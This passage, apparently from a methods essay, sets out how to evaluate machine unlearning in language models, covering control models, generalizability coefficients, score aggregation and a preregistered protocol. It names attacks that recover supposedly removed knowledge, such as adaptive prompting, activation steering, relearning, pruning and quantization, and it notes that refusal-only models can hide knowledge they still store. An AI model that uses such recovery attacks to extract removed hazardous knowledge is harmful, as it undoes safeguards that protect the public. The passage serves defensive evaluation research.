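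P(correct answer | trained with the records) − P(correct answer | trained without them).

If the original model gives Moshe Ben-David's birthplace 90 per cent of the time and retain models guess it 17 per cent of the time, the developer has to remove 73 points and may leave the other 17. For a dangerous skill, the reference is a model trained without *any* example of the skill, including examples outside the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be unable to list all of those. Using the untraining reference instead will set the standard too low, because that model may have learned the skill from other documents.

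### A crossed design

The earlier comparison of attacks on TOFU and WMDP was hard to interpret because the two sets of models differed in size, answer format and much else. A crossed design avoids this by applying every test to every model on every knowledge target.

A commenter on an AI-safety forum sketched a simple evaluation suite using n textbooks and n matching exams. Each model unlearns a different textbook and is then tested on every exam. The scores form an n × n grid, with a separate grid for each of k recovery strategies. Low scores on the diagonal show forgetting, and low scores elsewhere show collateral damage.

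The full suite would start from one original model trained on, say, six targets: two sets of invented biographies, two sets of news articles and two bodies of real knowledge from pretraining. Each unlearning method would remove all six in one run, so the suite would need a sixth as many runs as the commenter's grid. Testers would then score each target separately. They should start every relearning test from a fresh copy of the unlearned model, because relearning one target can bring back another.

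The table divides access into four levels. Each level has tests that developers know about and an attack that they have not seen.

| Access level | Tests known in advance | Example of a held-out attack |
|---|---|---|
| Replies under the developer's sampling settings | Plain questions, repeated samples | An adaptive attacker with new instructions |
| Replies and token probabilities under any settings | Unrestricted sampling, membership inference | An adaptive attacker that uses the probabilities |
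| Activations | Steering with an added vector | A disturbance at a different layer |
| Weights | Relearning from other facts about the target | Pruning, or relearning from a new kind of text |

Existing suites cover parts of this. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), for example, tries repeated sampling, repeating the key words of a question, and quantization. It scores forgetting as 1 − a/a₀, where a and a₀ are accuracy after and before unlearning. Like the recovery rate used in relearning tests, this score does not correct for guessing. It is better to measure the remaining knowledge as

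K = (u − r) / (o − r),

where u, r and o are the scores of the unlearned, retain and original models under the same attack with the same budget. K is 0 at the retain model's level and 1 at the original's. A negative K indicates over-forgetting, which is harmless for a dangerous fact but a failure for a deletion request. If o and r are nearly equal, K is meaningless and the testers should drop that target.

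The two bodies of real knowledge have no ordinary retain model. Testers could instead use a model trained before the facts existed, or train a small model from scratch on data that excludes them.

### Two scoring methods for every test

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) found that changing the position of the correct options raised GradDiff's unlearning score from 76.0 to 100. Unlearned models may favour the letter A whatever the question, so they can appear to retain the knowledge when most correct answers are at A and to have lost it when those answers move to D.

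In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much answer format matters for other safety properties. Switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One model scored 90 per cent on a bias test with answer options and 99 per cent without them. The two formats also had different graders, so the gap reflects the whole procedure and not just the options.

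The answer format can reverse a conclusion about unlearning. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest text they could add to a WMDP question to make a model answer correctly, and counted the search as a success if the text was short enough. When the model only had to prefer the right letter among four, the search succeeded slightly less often on RMU and NPO models than on the original. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU mostly lowered the success rate, but NPO tended to raise it above the original's. They recommend reporting a matrix of leakage across formats.

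Every test in the suite should therefore have at least two scores, such as a judge's verdict on the written reply and the probability of the correct answer compared with wrong answers of the same form. Testers should also check the scores on models whose contents they know. They need more than one check, because in the study of models that read images, Chen and colleagues found that the score that best separated models with and without the knowledge was less stable under quantization and relearning than the truth ratio.

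### Four control models

Testers should run the whole suite on four models whose condition they know before they run it on any unlearned model.

| Control | How to make it | What the suite should find |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Leave it alone | Full knowledge on every test |
| Retain model | Train without the targets | Only guesses, inferences and judging errors |
| Refusal-only model | Train the original to decline questions about the targets | Little knowledge on plain questions, nearly all of it after relearning |
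| Damaged model | Run gradient ascent on unrelated text | Knowledge of the targets, as far as the damage allows |

The refusal-only model shows whether an attack is strong enough to bring back facts that the model certainly still stores.

The damaged model shows how much damage alone can look like removal on a test. Testers should damage it using unrelated text, because gradient ascent on the forget set could also remove the facts. Several degrees of damage would be better than one, because if resistance to adaptive prompts rises steadily as general performance falls, testers can estimate how much of an unlearned model's resistance its own damage would explain.

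Tests of general ability can miss this damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also tested adjacent text, which comes from the same field as the forget set but covers knowledge the model is supposed to keep. After RMU unlearned dangerous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was about 10,000 times higher on the forget set and 100 times higher on adjacent text, but unchanged on general text. The kind of damage a method caused also varied across models and benchmarks, so testers have to measure it for each combination.

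One retain model is also too few. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that, at several learning rates, the results of unlearning depended on the original model's training path. An unlearned model could therefore match or differ from a particular retain model because of its training history. Testers can reduce this risk by training several retain models and comparing the unlearned model with the spread of their results.

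### How many targets, access levels and seeds

Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963. It splits the variance of a set of scores by source, then predicts how dependable the average score would be with more or fewer tests of each kind.

Suppose a pilot study of unlearned models finds these variances:

| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.3 | Some models resist better across all targets and access levels |
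| Model by target | 0.4 | The ranking of models changes with the target |
| Model by access level | 0.2 | The ranking changes with the access level |
| The rest | 0.1 | Other interactions and random error |

With n_t targets and n_a access levels, the generalizability coefficient is

G = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4/n_t + 0.2/n_a + 0.1/(n_t × n_a)).

It is the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models.

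| Targets | Access levels | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.78 |

A study with one benchmark and one kind of attack would thus give a ranking mostly specific to that benchmark and attack. Adding targets would raise G the most because the model-by-target variance is the largest, but with only one access level, G could not exceed 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.60 however many targets were added.

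These figures treat the access levels as a sample from a wider range of possible ones. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains that a researcher who cares only about the conditions actually tested can treat them as fixed, and the variance for that interaction then counts as signal instead of error. Consider a developer who wants to know only how models resist retraining. With six targets and that one access level, the coefficient is

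(0.3 + 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4/6 + 0.1/6) = 0.86.

So the separate score for the relevant access level is more dependable than the general average (0.71) and takes a quarter of the testing. It supports a narrower claim, but often the one the developer needs.

When the number of runs is limited, varying the test conditions is usually more useful than repeating the same test. Kishore simulated three language models grading 120 short texts, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of the same combination agreed closely, at about 0.93, but the reliability coefficient for a single grade was only 0.74 once the choice of model and wording counted as error. Five runs of one combination raised the coefficient to 0.78, while four grades spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

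Random seeds follow the same logic. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the seed used to train the original model from the seed used to unlearn it. With I training seeds and J unlearning seeds for each, the variance of the average result is

(σ²/I) × (c + (1 − c)/J),

where σ² is the total variance and c is the share due to training seeds. If c is 0.5, one original model unlearned ten times gives a variance of 0.55σ², whereas five originals unlearned once each give 0.20σ² with half as many unlearning runs. In their small experiment on TOFU, some methods, including gradient ascent, gave results across five training seeds that covered nearly the whole possible range. Training each original took about ten minutes.

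They also derive the best number of unlearning runs per original as √((1 − c)/c × training time/unlearning time), rounded up, where unlearning time includes evaluation. A full set of attacks may take far longer than ten minutes, in which case one run per original is best when c is 0.5.

The coefficient is uncertain when the pilot study includes few models and benchmarks, even if it has many scored answers. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks in four configurations, with 60,112 scored answers, and got a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879.

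A high coefficient is not evidence of validity either. Kishore built a bias towards longer texts into the simulated graders. Their average grade still correlated 0.88 with human grades and passed the usual checks, and the bias appeared only when Kishore tested for it directly. General damage to a model could similarly go undetected in unlearning evaluations. If damaged models resist every attack, the damage adds to the variance for "model" and raises the coefficient, which is another reason to run the damaged control.

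### Averages, harmonic means and worst cases

Suppose that three models have the following resistance scores at the four access levels, where 1 means no recovery beyond a retain model's level.

| Model | Scores | Average | Harmonic mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

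A ranks first by the average, but B ranks first by both the harmonic mean and the worst case. C ranks last by the harmonic mean, and A ranks last by the worst case. Dorna and colleagues also report that different ranking schemes produced very different rankings in their own results.

Averaging results is defensible when a good result makes up for a bad one. This is true of paraphrases and random seeds, which are interchangeable, and of equally important facts when the developer wants to know how many will leak. Averaging across access levels is hard to defend, because an attacker who can retrain model A will do so, which makes its resistance to prompts irrelevant.

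A harmonic mean suits qualities that are all necessary but that the developer can trade off to some extent, such as forgetting and usefulness. It needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and the ranking it gives can depend on whether the scale measures resistance or leakage. The harmonic mean of the leakage scores (one minus each score above) is about 0.07 for A and 0.42 for B, so A looks better than B when the data are scored as leakage but worse when the same data are scored as resistance.

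The worst case is the natural summary when an attacker chooses the method or when each person cares only about their own data. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues argue for it for the second reason, because a good average doesn't help someone whose records leak. Strong worst-case tests can take a lot of computation. One they describe trains 256 extra models and unlearns each of them 10,000 times, so they propose a weaker version that needs a single unlearning run. They also point out that deletion requests arrive one after another. In their experiment on an image classifier, one method reduced the model to random guessing after repeated requests, a failure that a test with one forget set would miss.

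A minimum is also sensitive to noise. If a model's true resistance is 0.60 against every attack and each score has an independent standard error of 0.05, the lowest of four scores will average about 0.55 and the lowest of 24 about 0.50. A developer who runs more attacks will therefore look worse. Worst-case scores are comparable only between suites of the same size, and they cover only the attacks that someone tried.

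### The case for a single number

There are serious arguments for combining the scores anyway. A release decision is yes or no, so somebody has to weigh the results, and others can criticize the weighting if the formula is published. With 24 separate scores, a company can advertise only the flattering ones. Averaging also reduces noise, which is why G rises from 0.30 to 0.71 in the example. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a composite separately, but they accept that combining several measures of the same concept can help when no single one is adequate.

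Most of these advantages do not require an index. A company can set a minimum for each relevant score in advance and release the model only if it passes them all, which gives a single decision and prevents picking scores afterwards. An index can improve precision, but in the example the separate score for retraining was more precise than the average. The exception from Bean and colleagues also applies only to measures of the *same* concept, so unless someone has shown that the tests share a common factor, separate scores with budget curves are the safer default. Gringras reaches a similar view about safety in general and argues that an interval as wide as 0 to 0.879 cannot support release decisions based on one composite score.

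An index is easier to defend for screening. A researcher choosing which of 200 model variants to test thoroughly can rank them by a weighted average, since a slightly wrong order does little harm. This holds only if nobody later cites the average as evidence that the top-ranked variant is safe.

### A protocol

The steps below would produce a usable evaluation and also test whether robustness is one construct.

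1. State the decision, the access levels it involves, a realistic attack budget for each, and the results that would change the decision.
2. Choose at least six targets. Check that the original and retain models clearly differ on each.
3. Run a pilot with about ten methods, estimate the variances, and use them to set the number of targets and seeds.
4. Collect about 30 unlearning methods that work in different ways. Train three originals with different seeds and unlearn each original once with every method, which gives 90 models. Keep only the last checkpoint of each run, because checkpoints from one run are not independent. Do not discard models that forget poorly, since a narrow range of scores lowers correlations.
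5. Run the suite on the four controls. Repair or drop any test that gives the wrong result.
6. Freeze the models, then have a separate team design the held-out attacks. For relearning, hold out facts as well as methods.
7. Preregister the scoring rules, the analysis and the predictions, which means recording them publicly before seeing any results.
8. Run every test, with both scoring methods, without telling the graders which model produced which answer.
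9. Report each access level separately, with budget curves and with intervals that treat the method as the unit.

Ninety models, six targets and four access levels make 2,160 combinations, each with several tests. Running them all would take a lot of computing, but small models would be enough for a first study.

Preregistration matters because there are many ways to score an answer. Gringras found that replacing the language-model judge with a simple search for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras also discovered that one set of preregistered questions did not test a safety property. Because the plan was public, Gringras had to make the change public too, and kept the questions in the study as a control. Uncertainty intervals also matter, but only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any uncertainty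 estimate or statistical test.

### Predictions that could fail

The number of independent methods limits what the study can show. Suppose that supporters of a single construct predict a correlation of 0.8 between resistance to prompts and resistance to retraining, and supporters of several constructs predict 0.3. With 12 methods, the 95 per cent intervals around those two values are about 0.42 to 0.94 and −0.33 to 0.75, which overlap enough that many results would be compatible with both predictions. With 30 methods, the intervals are about 0.62 to 0.90 and −0.07 to 0.60, which do not overlap.

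Smaller samples also give unstable answers. Peleg and colleagues recalculated the correlations between their internal measures and attack success on the 26 or 27 runs that had clearly unlearned something, leaving out one run at a time. Only the correlations for worked examples were both stable and statistically significant. Including related methods, such as NPO and SimNPO, reduces the effective sample size further. Desai and colleagues handled a similar problem by resampling whole families of models to calculate intervals, and the same procedure would work for families of unlearning methods.

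Correlations alone are a weak test, so the protocol should also include prediction. Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks with a simple model from educational testing. Applied to unlearning, it would give the probability that model i reveals fact j as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where θᵢ is how readily the model reveals removed knowledge and bⱼ is how hard the fact is to extract. The analyst hides a fifth of the results and fits the rest twice, once with a single θ for each model and once with a separate θ for each access level. If one property lies behind all the results, the single θ should predict the hidden ones about as well. If there are several, the separate values should do better.

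This is better than the usual indices of whether data have one dimension. Across more than 200 public datasets, *Refactor Analysis* (2026) found that most of these indices were not meaningfully related to how well a one-factor model could reconstruct the data. The exceptions were the average correlation between items and the share of variance explained.

The two answers can then make opposing predictions:

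| Evidence | One construct | Several constructs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden results | One θ per model predicts as well as one per access level | Separate values predict clearly better |
| Correlations across methods, corrected for unreliability | Attacks at different access levels agree about as well as attacks at the same level | Attacks at the same level agree clearly better |
| Reversals, where one method does better against prompts and worse against retraining | They mostly disappear with new seeds | They recur with new seeds and both scoring methods |
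| Held-out attacks | Results at any access level predict them about equally well | Results at the same access level predict them best |

If separate values predict clearly better than one value, and the reversals recur, that would be evidence against a single construct. If one value predicts just as well, that would be evidence against several constructs only if the analyst had first shown on simulated data that the study could detect two. The analyst should exclude the controls from these calculations, because adding refusal-only models would lower the correlations by design.

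Even if a single θ explains the scores best, that result would not show what θ represents. The analyst should repeat the comparison with damage and the strength of unlearning held constant, since either could make all the scores rise together. The experiment suggested earlier, in which the original models are trained on none, half or all of a target's facts, would be an even better test. If θ reflects stored knowledge, it should rise with the number of facts, and so should the scores at every access level.

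Both answers could be wrong, because both assume that scores from two attacks at the same access level will agree, at least after correcting for noise. If two prompt attacks gave reliable scores but ranked the 30 methods in unrelated orders, there would be no general prompt resistance to measure, and an evaluator could report only how each model did against each attack.
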